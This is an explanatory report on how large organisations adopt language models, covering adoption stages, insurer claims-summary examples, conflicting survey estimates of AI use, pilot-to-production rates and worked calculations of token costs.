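# Why large organisations have been slow to deploy language models, and how to judge the claims made for them

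## What companies buy and what adoption means

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text or code in response to instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on such models. Businesses use them to draft letters, summarise documents, answer customers' questions and write software. Most large organisations now have access to a model in some form, but far fewer have made one part of their main work or can quantify the gains. Economists, consultants and vendors disagree about why, and about whether adoption is slow. They disagree partly because people use "adoption" to mean anything from paying for a subscription to reorganising a department.

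### How the models work

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, notes in its documentation that a model at this stage is not very good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore train it further to do both. The model then produces a plausible continuation of the text it is given, and the continuation is usually correct. When a model states as fact something that is false or that its sources do not support, people call this a hallucination.

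Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 words of English. At the Australian insurer Suncorp, a model has processed 2.738 billion words to produce about 1.8 million summaries of insurance claims, according to *From frictionless claims payments to faster natural disaster response* by Bennett, the company's chief information officer. That is about 1,500 words, or 2,000 tokens, processed for each summary.

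A model has no information about a particular customer's insurance claim unless somebody supplies the documents. Retrieval means fetching documents and giving them to the model so that it can base its answer on them. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends retrieval to tie answers to documents and reduce hallucination. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) describes it as one of the most common ways for European insurers to give a model their own data.

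An agent is a system in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps on its own. To handle an insurance claim, for example, it might look up the policy, check the weather on the day of the loss and work out a payment. This independence is often limited. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents for live use or trials and found that 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

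### Three ways to buy a model

The simplest purchase is a licence per employee, often called a seat. OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business* describes a fixed charge per user, which covers a limited amount of use. Large organisations can no longer buy much this way, because since August 2026 OpenAI has capped new Business subscriptions at 200 seats and directed bigger customers to its Enterprise contracts.

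Metered access suits a company that wants a model inside its own software. The company's program sends text to the vendor's model through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to call another), and the vendor charges for every token sent or received. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the example of a 10-token request and a 20-token reply, which are billed as 30 tokens, though some models have different prices for input and output.

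A company can also run an open-weight model itself, on its own or rented machines. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. The company then pays for hardware and engineers instead of tokens, and can keep sensitive data within its systems. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models, which are available only through a vendor. The other three had specific reasons for using open-weight models, such as workloads that would have been too expensive to run through a vendor, or regulations against sharing data.

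Vendors now combine seats with metering. Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* describes a seat fee that covers only access, with all tokens billed on top at API rates. Customers on older seats with built-in usage limits lose those seats when their contracts come up for renewal. Under OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*, Enterprise customers draw on a shared pool of credits or pay for tokens in dollars. The number of seats therefore shows how many people may use a model, and the metered bill shows roughly how much text it processed, but neither shows what the text was for.

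### Five stages of adoption

Adoption comes in degrees, and five stages cover the range:

1. Access: employees or developers can use a model under an arrangement that the organisation has made.
2. Individual use: employees use a model for tasks of their own choosing, and no business process depends on their doing so.
3. Pilot: the organisation runs a limited trial on which its normal work does not depend.
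4. Production use: the model is in routine use in live work, with someone responsible for the result.
5. Deep integration: the organisation has redesigned core business processes around the model.

The stages from the pilot onwards describe a use case, meaning a specific task in a specific process for which an organisation uses a model. An example is summarising home claims for the staff who handle them. "AI in claims" is too broad to be a use case, and if an insurer reports progress on it, readers can't tell what has progressed.

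Claims summaries make a good example because the task is ordinary. A file on a flooded house can run to dozens of pages of notes, letters and builders' reports, and whoever answers the customer's call has to find out where the claim stands. This kind of work is also common. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a US Census Bureau study, ranks document analysis third among workers' uses of generative AI, after writing and searching for information.

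An insurer reaches the stage of access by signing a contract. Gülen (2026) reported in January 2026 that Allianz, the German insurance group, was making Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code available to every employee. The contract and the list of accounts are enough to show access, but they don't show whether anyone has logged in.

Individual use begins when a claims handler pastes some notes into a chat assistant and asks for the gist. Usage logs can show this, but the number of users they show depends on the threshold for counting someone. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) points out that Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts anyone who has taken one intentional action in the past 28 days as an active user. A handler who tried the assistant once this month therefore counts the same as one who opens it for every claim. Microsoft also counts habitual users, who have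 used Copilot in at least nine of the past twelve weeks, and an insurer would learn more from that stricter measure.

Company logs also miss people who use a private account. Arntz, Baum and colleagues, in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, drew on a survey of nearly 10,000 employees in Germany and found that AI was spreading through employees' own initiative as well as through their employers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that some American firms have not adopted AI but have workers who use it, while others have adopted it without their workers using it in their tasks. Not every organisation therefore goes through the stages in order.

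Hollard, another Australian insurer, was piloting a claims summariser when iTnews published *Hollard Insurance pilots AI in claims division*. A Hollard manager reported that reviewing a claim took 70% less time and that testing had found no hallucinations. However, the summaries missed the customer's mood and, as a result, sometimes missed signs that a customer was vulnerable. The manager's phrase "if we deployed this tomorrow" shows that the tool had not yet been deployed. Good evidence of a pilot would be a defined group of users, an end date and a result that the insurer agreed in advance would count as success. An insurer is still running a pilot if it could switch the tool off and handle claims normally the next working day.

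Suncorp has the same use case in production. About 1,500 claims staff can use its tool, according to Insurance Business' *Suncorp eyes AI, platform overhaul*, and Bennett says it saves between five and 30 minutes per review. Both figures are the company's own. The 1.8 million summaries are weaker evidence than they look. Bennett says Suncorp handles only tens of thousands of claims a year, so many of the summaries must concern the same claim, and the total does not show how many anyone read. To confirm production use, an outsider would want to know the share of live claims in which a handler opened the summary, and who is responsible when a summary is wrong.

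At the stage of deep integration, the work around the summary has changed too. Allianz's Project Nemo handles Australian claims of up to A$500 for food spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* explains how seven agents divide the job. They check the cover, the weather and the signs of fraud, and propose a payment. The last agent summarises what the others decided, and a person reads the summary and decides on the payment. That person now approves finished work that a handler used to do from scratch. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* gives the processing time as under a day, against about seven days before. Evidence for this stage should consist of such before-and-after records of the steps, staffing and duration of the process. Nemo has them, but only for a very small part of an insurer's business.

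A new executive post is weaker evidence of adoption, because it shows only what a company intends. iTnews' *Suncorp drives AI more deeply into insurance processes* reports that Suncorp has created such a post, partly to take advantage of AI in selling insurance.

Published figures often count different stages of adoption together. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of insurers were "actively using" generative AI, but most of these were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The "deployed agents" that Pan and colleagues analyse include pilots, which make up six of their 20 interview cases. The wording of survey questions matters as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked American firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services"; since then it has asked about use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026).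 A firm that used AI only to draft job advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one without changing how it used AI.

### The adoption gap

The adoption gap is the difference between having access to models and using them at scale with a measurable, though not necessarily large, return. An organisation has closed it when models are in production use, or beyond, across a substantial part of its work and it can compare the results with what would have happened otherwise. S&P Global (2026) reported that Suncorp's chief executive said AI deployments had helped improve the company's expense ratio. That may well be right, but expense ratios change for many reasons, so measuring the return would require estimating how much of the improvement was due to AI.

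People often confuse the gap with low use by individual employees, or with a poor return from a system that is fully deployed. Suppose three insurers each have 10,000 employees and have given all of them access to a model.

The first company, an insurer, has a wide adoption gap. Every week 9,000 people consult a chat assistant, but claims, underwriting and payments run exactly as they did in 2022, and nobody has measured a saving.

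Hardly anyone at the second company opens the assistant, but its claims and underwriting systems add a summary to every file overnight, and staff read it like any other page. In a comparison with offices that received the system later, the estimated saving was several times the cost, so there is no gap despite the low individual use.

The third insurer installed the same systems, made the same comparison and found that they cost more than they save. It has no adoption gap either, but it made a bad purchase. It should probably switch the systems off, whereas the first insurer might benefit from more staff training.

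### Competing explanations

Cost is the simplest explanation for the gap, although token charges may be the smaller part of it. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed considered the cost of running their models negligible compared with the pay of the experts whose time the models saved. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), based on a survey of 3,235 business leaders, attributes the expense to moving from pilot to production. A pilot can run on tidied data with a small team, but production requires links to existing systems, security reviews, compliance checks and maintenance, and a project planned for three months can take 18.

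Others blame unreliability, and the checking and legal liability it brings. Reliability was the top development challenge in the study by Pan and colleagues. But the risk that worries companies most may not be the main obstacle to adoption. Insurers that responded to EIOPA named hallucination as the top risk of generative AI, yet when asked what hinders adoption, they put data privacy and security, regulatory compliance and a lack of skilled staff first.

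Much office work may also be unsuited to these models. *Position* (2026), a paper against using LLMs for every corporate task, advises companies to start with frequent, repeatable work that has a stable format and explicit criteria for success, such as routing support tickets. If only a modest share of a company's work fits that description, slow adoption is partly good judgement.

A fourth explanation is that reorganising work takes years, whatever the technology. According to the literature reviewed in *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), firms bought earlier technologies first and learned to use them later. In Deloitte's survey, 84% of companies had not redesigned jobs around AI, which is hard to reconcile with the 64% that reported redesigning key processes or transforming the business more deeply. Young regards the organisational diagnosis as "no longer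 contested", but that is too strong, because the failure figures behind it come from different populations and methods, as Young also warns, and one of them is a forecast.

Finally, adoption may not be slow. Chatterji and colleagues, who work for OpenAI or under contract to it, found that the output of ChatGPT Enterprise, measured in tokens, grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output grew roughly fourfold among organisations that had already adopted it by June 2025, so new customers do not account for all of the increase. This growth makes it unlikely that licences are lying idle, but there could still be a persistent gap between using the tool and changing how work is done. Tokens measure the volume of text, not the stage of adoption, and the most common uses in the data were writing, communication and pulling information together, which employees can do without any change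 to the process around them.

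## How widely and how deeply large organisations use language models

American surveys of AI use at work in the last two months of 2025 produced figures from 18% to 78%. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys counted different things. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. A survey of individuals found that 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta estimated from its survey of executives that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI, and 54% at firms that used LLMs. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, compares the three surveys.

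### Why estimates for the same months differ

The "adoption rate" of AI could fairly mean the share of firms that use it, the share of employees who work at those firms, or the share of employees who use it themselves. For example, an economy might have one firm with 910 employees and nine firms with ten each. If only the large firm uses AI, and 91 of its staff use it themselves, the three rates are 10%, 91% and 9% respectively.

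The American economy is similarly lopsided. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but provide only 27% of jobs, while those with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms and provide 56% of jobs. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey counts each firm once, so its 18% figure mostly describes small businesses. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty weights firms by headcount. It also draws a much larger share of its answers about AI from companies with at least 250 employees, 27% against about 2% in the Census survey. The worker survey, the Real-Time Population Survey, samples individuals, many of whom work for large employers.

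Weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the Census Bureau study, also gives the Census figure weighted by employment, which is 32%. Allen considers the make-up of the samples the most important cause of the differences, but the Atlanta Fed's 78% is still 46 percentage points higher, even though both figures account for firm size.

Differences in the questions and in who answers them probably explain much of the rest. The Census Bureau asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks. Its earlier question was narrower, and Allen suspects that some respondents still think the current one means substantial use. The person filling in the form may also not know what other departments do, and 10% to 11% of respondents say they don't know. Executives should know more about their firms, but they may feel pressure to report AI use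 as a sign of efficiency. Non-response also weakens the Census Bureau's survey, since only about 10% of the businesses approached replied while it was asking extra questions about AI, although that still produced about 117,000 respondents.

The surveys also cover different technologies. The Census question includes all AI and lists machine learning and voice recognition among its examples, so a firm with a speech-recognising phone line could answer yes without having used an LLM. The Atlanta Fed's 78% is just as broad, but its 54% is the only one of these figures that covers LLMs alone. The worker survey's 41% comes close, since it covers generative AI (LLMs plus tools such as image generators).

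Surveys of managers tend to produce high figures in other countries too. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The consultancy McKinsey put the figure at nearly nine in ten in mid-2026. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, points out that 36% of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, and that respondents were reporting regular use in at least one business function. Regular use by the marketing department alone would therefore count.

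Payment records don't depend on what survey respondents know or are willing to admit. Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payment, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* gives a rate of 46.6% for December 2025, and the rate had reached 55.9% by September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, which overstates the finding because the data cover only Ramp's customers. Ramp's index also leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, and it counts a firm with one subscription the same as a firm with thousands.

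| Source | What the percentage counts | Technology | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | Firms, each counted once | All AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau survey, reweighted | Firms, weighted by employment | All AI | 32% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | Firms, weighted by employment | All AI | 78% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | Firms, weighted by employment | LLMs | 54% |
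| Real-Time Population Survey | Individual workers | Generative AI | 41% |
| Ramp index | Ramp's business customers | Paid AI products | 46.6% |

The Atlanta Fed's figure of 54% of firms is probably the best guide to access at large organisations. Allen treats the survey as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools, and a firm counted in the 54% may have given them to very few people.

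### What the Census series shows over time

The Census survey is the only one of these sources that the government repeats every two weeks, so it is the natural place to look for a trend, though it has produced one false alarm. The series began in September 2023, when 3.7% of firms said they used AI (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share rose to about 14% in July 2025 and then slipped to about 12% in August. In September, the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart of the drop and declared in its title that adoption was trending down among large companies.

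The sample was small for such a strong conclusion. Later in 2025, about 20,000 firms answered each survey, and about 440 of them (2.2%) had 250 or more employees. With so few large firms, chance can move a single result by about three percentage points in either direction. Averaging several surveys reduces this error, but the rate for all firms was still rising, by four points in the year to October 2025.

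Nobody can tell whether the dip would have lasted, because on November 17, 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use from producing goods or services to any business function. It had interviewed respondents and found that some did not think of their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Ramp, which had criticised the old wording for months, quotes these findings. With the new question, the reported national rate rose from about 10% to about 18%. The rate rose by 159% among manufacturers, compared with 47% in professional services, which suggests that manufacturers had mostly been using AI in their offices and correctly left it out when asked about production.

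The break is even bigger for large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew Apollo's chart with the later data and found that about 30% of firms with 250 or more employees were answering yes by February 2026. By early October the figure was 40.7%, averaged over six surveys. The rise over those eight months is real growth, since both figures come from the same wording, but much of the full rise from 12% to 40.7% came from the change in wording.

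AI use changed less among small firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports no significant change between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with fewer than 20 employees. In Willison's October figures, the smallest firms, those with one to four employees, were slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to nine (23.3% versus 21.1%).

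A firm of 250 people is also small by the standards of a bank or an airline. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds rates of AI use of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Even in these industries, which are the most suitable for AI, many very large firms did not report using it in any function. Some of them presumably used it without their respondent knowing.

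The wording changed again in October 2026. An executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", so the Census Bureau now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. It also replaced the list of examples, which now includes customer service agents and writing code. In Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share of all firms using AI was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two, so any confusion over the new name made little difference to the national figure.

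Payment data point to slower growth in the autumn. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that adoption was growing more slowly among Ramp's customers, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that their AI spending grew 1.65% in October. More than half of these customers already pay for AI, so slower growth in adoption is not surprising, and spending was still at a record high.

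### How much of the work it reaches

These rates don't measure how much of a firm's work involves AI. To measure that, the Census Bureau added questions about 15 business functions between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. Among all AI users, the most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Firms were least likely to use AI in distribution, production and sourcing, where much of the work is physical and a mistake can stop a delivery.

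These percentages count firms equally, so they again describe small businesses more than large ones. A plumbing company with six employees may have no more than three functions in which it could use AI. The pattern across functions is more informative because it shows that firms use AI more often to support the business than to run its main operations. Workers' tasks show a similar pattern. At firms where employees used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, compared with 47% for document analysis, and two-thirds of AI-using firms said it only assisted with tasks and did not replace any.

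Time spent is another measure of depth, and it is low. In the worker survey, 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week, under a third of those who used it at all. Executives in the Atlanta Fed survey most often reported using it for an hour a week or less, and Yotzov and colleagues found an average of 1.5 hours a week in their four countries. In Deloitte's survey, a little under 60% of employees had access to approved tools and fewer than 60% of those used them in their daily work, which implies that barely a third of all employees did so.

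A few companies spend far more on AI than the rest. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) puts the heaviest users' spending in July 2026 at more than 600 times the typical company's, which implies that the typical company spent about $12 per employee or less that month. An average across firms would describe neither group.

Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use stays level from Monday to Friday and drops sharply at weekends, like their spending on company cards. Stevens reads this as evidence that people still direct most of the work. The inference is reasonable for coding and research, which an agent could continue on a Sunday. It is weaker for invoices or insurance claims, because an automatic process would also have less to do when fewer arrive.

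### What companies tell their investors

The best attempt to measure deep integration at the largest companies uses what they tell investors. Every year American listed companies describe their business in a filing called a 10-K, and securities law forbids materially false or misleading statements. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, collected the filings of 510 companies that belonged to the S&P 500 share index between 2016 and 2025. They extracted every paragraph that mentioned AI and had an OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, give each company a score for each year:

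1. The company does not mention AI, or mentions it only as a risk or as something other firms do.
2. It is exploring AI or building up the ability to use it.
3. It uses AI in particular products or processes but does not emphasise any financial effect.
4. It uses AI in production and expects specific results, such as savings or revenue.
5. AI is central to its strategy and finances and runs through its operations.

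In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5, which Yu and colleagues call deep integration, and another 10% scored 4. The combined share of 21% was up from 5% in 2022. Another 18% reported no AI use. About two-thirds of the companies that scored 5 were technology companies, so only about one in 25 companies outside technology scored that high. No bank or insurer scored 5, and about 85% of banks and 61% of insurers scored 3.

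The 21% figure is probably too low as an estimate of production use, and it does not show that banks are stuck in pilots. Yu and colleagues label the third level "pilot", but their own example is Fiserv, a payments company whose filing describes AI that it already uses in customer service and against fraud. Fiserv scores below a 4 because it does not attach a financial result to that use. The study therefore measures how important a company says AI is to its business as much as how far the company has deployed it.

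A high score also doesn't necessarily involve an LLM. The passage that earned Meta a 5 begins with the systems that rank posts and help advertisers, which are mostly a different kind of AI. Companies also leave out of their filings anything too minor to interest an investor, and they have an incentive to use confident language, since a claim that AI is "core" to a strategy is hard to prove false. Yu and colleagues compared their average scores by industry with Census and Ramp data and found correlations of 0.76 and, for 2025, 0.87. This supports the ranking of industries but can't confirm the 11% figure.

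The study's profit results resemble a J-curve, in which performance first worsens while a firm reorganises around a technology and then improves. Yu and colleagues compared each company with itself over time. Outside the technology sector, a company's profit margin was nearly three percentage points lower at level 3 than when it did not report using AI, and 12.6 points higher at level 5. Among technology companies, margins were about five points higher at level 5, with no dip at lower levels.

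There are good reasons to be careful with the curve. Only 19 companies outside technology reached the top level, so a few unusually profitable ones could produce most of the gain. The dip is no longer statistically significant once the comparison allows for industry-wide changes in a given year, though the gain at the top remains. Yu and colleagues also point out that a company whose profits are growing can afford more AI. They found no link between adoption and revenue per employee, their measure of productivity. Similarly, nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not yet affected productivity at their firms. If AI had made the deeply integrated companies much more profitable by making their staff more productive, one would expect some sign of it in revenue per employee.

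### What a vendor can see from inside

*How Organizations Use AI*, by Chatterji and colleagues, uses OpenAI's records of what employees do with ChatGPT Enterprise, which outside researchers don't have. OpenAI employed or paid everyone who wrote the paper, and it has an obvious interest in the finding that companies use its product more and more. The results are still useful if the reader keeps in mind that every organisation in the usage data is a paying customer.

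Among American listed companies, the median company with an Enterprise account had 2,934 employees in 2024, against 424 for the median company without one. Companies in the top 5% by revenue were nearly ten percentage points more likely to adopt. But among adopters, larger companies sent fewer messages per employee and had a smaller share of employees actively using the product. One would expect this if head office signs a contract for everybody and departments then find uses for it at their own pace.

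Both technical and non-technical staff used the product. Six months after a company adopted it, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users at the average firm, and executives 9%. Junior employees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same company. In a given week, more than half of active users used the product to write documentation or technical text, and large shares used it for messages, research, planning or legal work.

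This shows individual use spreading widely, but it shows little about production use or deep integration. The data exclude use through the API, private accounts and other vendors' products. Chatterji and colleagues also don't know how many employees are in each role, so they can't say what share of a company's lawyers or accountants use the tool. A company that had redesigned its main process around a model through the API could appear in this study as a light user.

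### How many pilots reach production

Another measure of depth is how many trials become part of normal work. Three surveys report this, all by firms that sell advice or research to the companies concerned.

Deloitte ran its large survey in August and September 2025, among directors and senior executives in 24 countries who were directly involved in their company's AI projects. A quarter said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. The second figure is a hope, since the share of organisations at that level would have to more than double in half a year, and Deloitte warns that such projects can badly overrun.

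Bain's *Executive Survey*, from the third quarter of 2025, has only 197 respondents but separates results by type of work. About 40% of pilots in software development and 32% in customer service had reached production at scale, compared with between a fifth and a third in sales, marketing and general office work. With a sample this size, each of these figures could easily be off by seven percentage points. Bain presents them as evidence against the idea that AI never gets past the pilot, a conclusion in which it has a commercial interest because it helps companies deploy AI. Most pilots in every category had still not reached scale, and only 23% of respondents could point to higher revenue or lower costs.

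S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) has the gloomiest numbers. The share of companies that abandoned most of their AI projects before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year, and the average organisation dropped 46% of its proofs of concept. S&P Global sells market research, so it has less to gain from optimism than a consultancy does. However, its survey of 1,006 people, from October and November 2024, is two years old and covers AI projects of every kind.

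The surveys are compatible. If a company drops 46% of its trials, the other 54% include some in production and some still running, and Bain's and Deloitte's figures fit within that. None of the surveys comes near the often-repeated claim that 95% of pilots fail. A dropped pilot is also not necessarily a failure, since a trial is meant to find out cheaply whether something works. It is more worrying when the technology performs well in a pilot but can't be extended, as about a third of Bain's disappointed respondents reported. About as many said it had cost more to develop than they expected.

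### The reasons firms give for holding back

Companies that already have AI projects report several obstacles. The five most common in S&P Global's survey were doubts about accuracy and tight budgets (29% each), followed by resistance from staff, resistance from customers and a shortage of skills (27% or 28% each). For generative AI, respondents also named data privacy and security (38% each). Deloitte's respondents put workers' lack of skills first. Bain found that most concerns had eased a little over time, but those about security and privacy had grown, especially among companies that had moved from pilots to production.

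These answers explain why projects stall, but they are less useful for explaining why other firms, most of them small, never started. The Census Bureau's interviews showed that some small firms may not see the question as applying to them. Adoption barely grew among firms with fewer than 20 employees in early 2026, which suggests that falling prices and better models were not enough to change their minds.

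S&P Global's interviews suggest how the reasons for holding back may change with company size. A technical manager at a manufacturer with revenue of $100 million to $250 million was resisting pressure from senior executives to buy AI, because the benefits didn't cover the cost of integration and a paid product seemed no better than free ChatGPT. A manager at a retailer with over 10,000 employees said the company had already decided to use generative AI but feared exposing confidential data. The retailer was therefore spending more on checks before switching it on than it had for almost anything earlier. Two interviews can't establish a general pattern, but the contrast is plausible.

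### Whether "slow" is the right word

Large organisations have been slow to adopt language models relative to what the models can do. The models can draft, summarise and search well enough for everyday office work, which nearly every large organisation has plenty of. Yet even when weighted by employment, only 41% of American firms had workers using AI in their tasks at the turn of 2026. Software companies and banks can buy the same models, but 70% of software companies had deeply integrated AI in 2025, while no banks had. Part of that difference is because software companies sell AI as a product, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

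Yu and colleagues defend the slower firms on grounds of accuracy and caution. On accuracy, they cite research in which leading models fell short of the average worker on most tasks, which matters if a company wants to automate a whole process. Such results date quickly as new models appear, and they matter less where an employee edits the model's drafts. On caution, theoretical work by Acemoglu and Lensman shows that when a new technology might cause serious damage, and nobody yet knows how likely that is, gradual adoption can be best because later users learn from the experience of earlier ones. A bank that waits for its competitors to make the first mistakes may be behaving sensibly, although if every bank waited, none would have any experience to learn from.

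AI adoption has been fast compared with that of earlier technologies, at least at the stage of buying and trying. Bain says that AI has spread across companies' departments far more rapidly than any previous wave of technology, but gives no figures for the earlier waves. *AI Adoption in America*, by McElheran, Li and colleagues, provides a more modest comparison, with fewer than 6% of American firms, or 18% when weighted by employment, using any of five older AI technologies in 2018, among them machine learning and voice recognition. The Census Bureau's figures for all AI at the turn of 2026 were 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment, though the questions were not the same. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows that the share of workers using generative AI at work rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025.

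Fast adoption is easy at this stage, however, because a subscription requires no new machinery and an employee can start using it the same afternoon. With earlier technologies, the slow part was reorganising work, which took years. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so it is too early to say whether companies are reorganising any faster this time.

Firms' own forecasts are perhaps the fairest standard, because firms already allow for budgets, regulators and reluctant staff when they make them. Simple use of AI has matched or exceeded these forecasts. At the start of 2025, about 9% of American firms expected to be using AI within six months, and about that many were by the end of June. At the end of the year, about 21% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and 21.7% were using it in late June. In April 2026, 23.0% expected to be using it within six months, and 24.6% were by early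 October. Respondents to S&P Global's survey underestimated adoption. In late 2023, 47% expected to have deployed generative AI a year later, and 60% of those surveyed a year later had done so.

Expectations about depth were much less accurate. In S&P Global's survey of late 2024, respondents most commonly expected generative AI to be fully integrated across their organisation by the end of 2025. Yu and colleagues found that, in 2025, 11% of S&P 500 companies had deeply integrated AI of any kind.

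## What a deployment costs

For most office tasks, the charge for the model is small compared with the wages of the people who do the work. Connecting the model to company systems, preparing the data and maintaining the system probably cost more than the model in most cases. The main exception is programming with agents, which is where several of the large firms that overran their AI budgets in 2026 overspent.

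### The parts of the cost

An insurer that wanted a claims summariser like Suncorp's would pay for some parts once and keep paying for others as long as it used the tool.

| Part of the cost | What the insurer pays for | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Licences or tokens | Seats, or the text that the model processes | Continuously |
| Computing infrastructure | Storage, search and logs, plus processors if it runs its own model | Continuously, after any purchase of hardware |
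| Connection to company systems | Links to the claims system and its access rights | Mostly once |
| Data preparation | Scanning letters, removing duplicates, correcting labels | Once, then as new kinds of document arrive |
| Security and legal review | Checks on privacy, contracts and regulation | Once, then when the model or the law changes |
| Training | Teaching handlers what the tool can and can't do | At launch, then for new staff |
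| Evaluation | Testing summaries against claims with known answers | Before launch, then after every change |
| Maintenance | Repairs, monitoring and support | Continuously |

Security and legal reviews can turn up terms that are important to an insurer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most capable generally available model, says that Fable models require 30 days of data retention by default, for safety monitoring. An insurer whose files contain medical reports has to decide whether its privacy commitments allow that. Keeping processing in the United States costs 10% more per token. The page also lists three successive versions of Fable and one period when customers could not use it. The insurer should repeat its tests on each new version and have a fallback for interruptions.

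Companies rarely publish what they spend on integration, data work and reviews, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Five specialists at $200,000 a year each would cost $250,000 for a three-month project, or $1.5 million if the project took 18 months, as Deloitte warns it can.

### How a vendor calculates a metered bill

The basic formula is:

**bill = requests × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)**

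Input is everything the company sends to the model, including documents and instructions, and output is everything the model writes. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2.

A claims handler asks for a 300-word summary of a 30-page file. At 500 words a page, the file has 15,000 words, or about 20,000 tokens, and the summary has about 400. The input costs 16 cents and the output 1.6 cents, so the request costs 17.6 cents. An insurer with 50,000 claims a year would pay $8,800 to summarise each one once.

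Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and vendors charge for it as output. If the model produces 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the cost rises to about 38 cents, although the handler receives the same 300 words.

An agent costs more because each call to the model has to include everything that has happened so far. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls on the same claim to check the cover, the weather and the builder's invoices. At each call the model writes 500 tokens and its tools return another 1,500. The first call has 20,000 input tokens, the second 22,000 and the last 58,000. The 20 calls use 780,000 input tokens, which cost $6.24, and 10,000 output tokens, which cost 40 cents. The total of $6.64 is 38 times the price of the single summary.

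Oz points out in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that an agent's bill grows with the square of the session's length. The bill approaches that rate of growth as sessions get longer. In this example, the original file makes up much of the input, so doubling the number of calls to 40 roughly triples the bill, to $19.68.

Caching removes most of this extra cost. The vendor stores the part of the input that hasn't changed and charges much less to reuse it, 20 cents per million tokens for Fable 5.2. Storing it adds a surcharge, which is 25% of the normal input price for short-term storage on Anthropic's rate card for Mythos 5.1, an earlier model. If Fable 5.2 has the same surcharge, the agent would pay 58 cents to store 58,000 tokens, 14 cents to reuse them in later calls and 40 cents for output, or $1.12 in all.

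| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per claim | Cost of 50,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One summary | 20,000 | 400 | $0.18 | $8,800 |
| One summary with reasoning | 20,000 | 5,400 | $0.38 | $18,800 |
| Agent with 20 calls, no caching | 780,000 | 10,000 | $6.64 | $332,000 |
| Agent with 20 calls and caching | 780,000 | 10,000 | $1.12 | $56,000 |

Caching lowers the agent's average price to $1.42 per million tokens, compared with a list price of $8 for input alone. This helps explain why Ramp finds that businesses' effective prices are well below list prices. Smaller models also cost less. Oz gives prices for Claude Haiku 4.5 that are an eighth of Fable's, which would reduce the cost of the single summary to about two cents. Anthropic's rate card for Mythos 5.1 offers batch processing at half price for work that can wait, such as overnight summaries.

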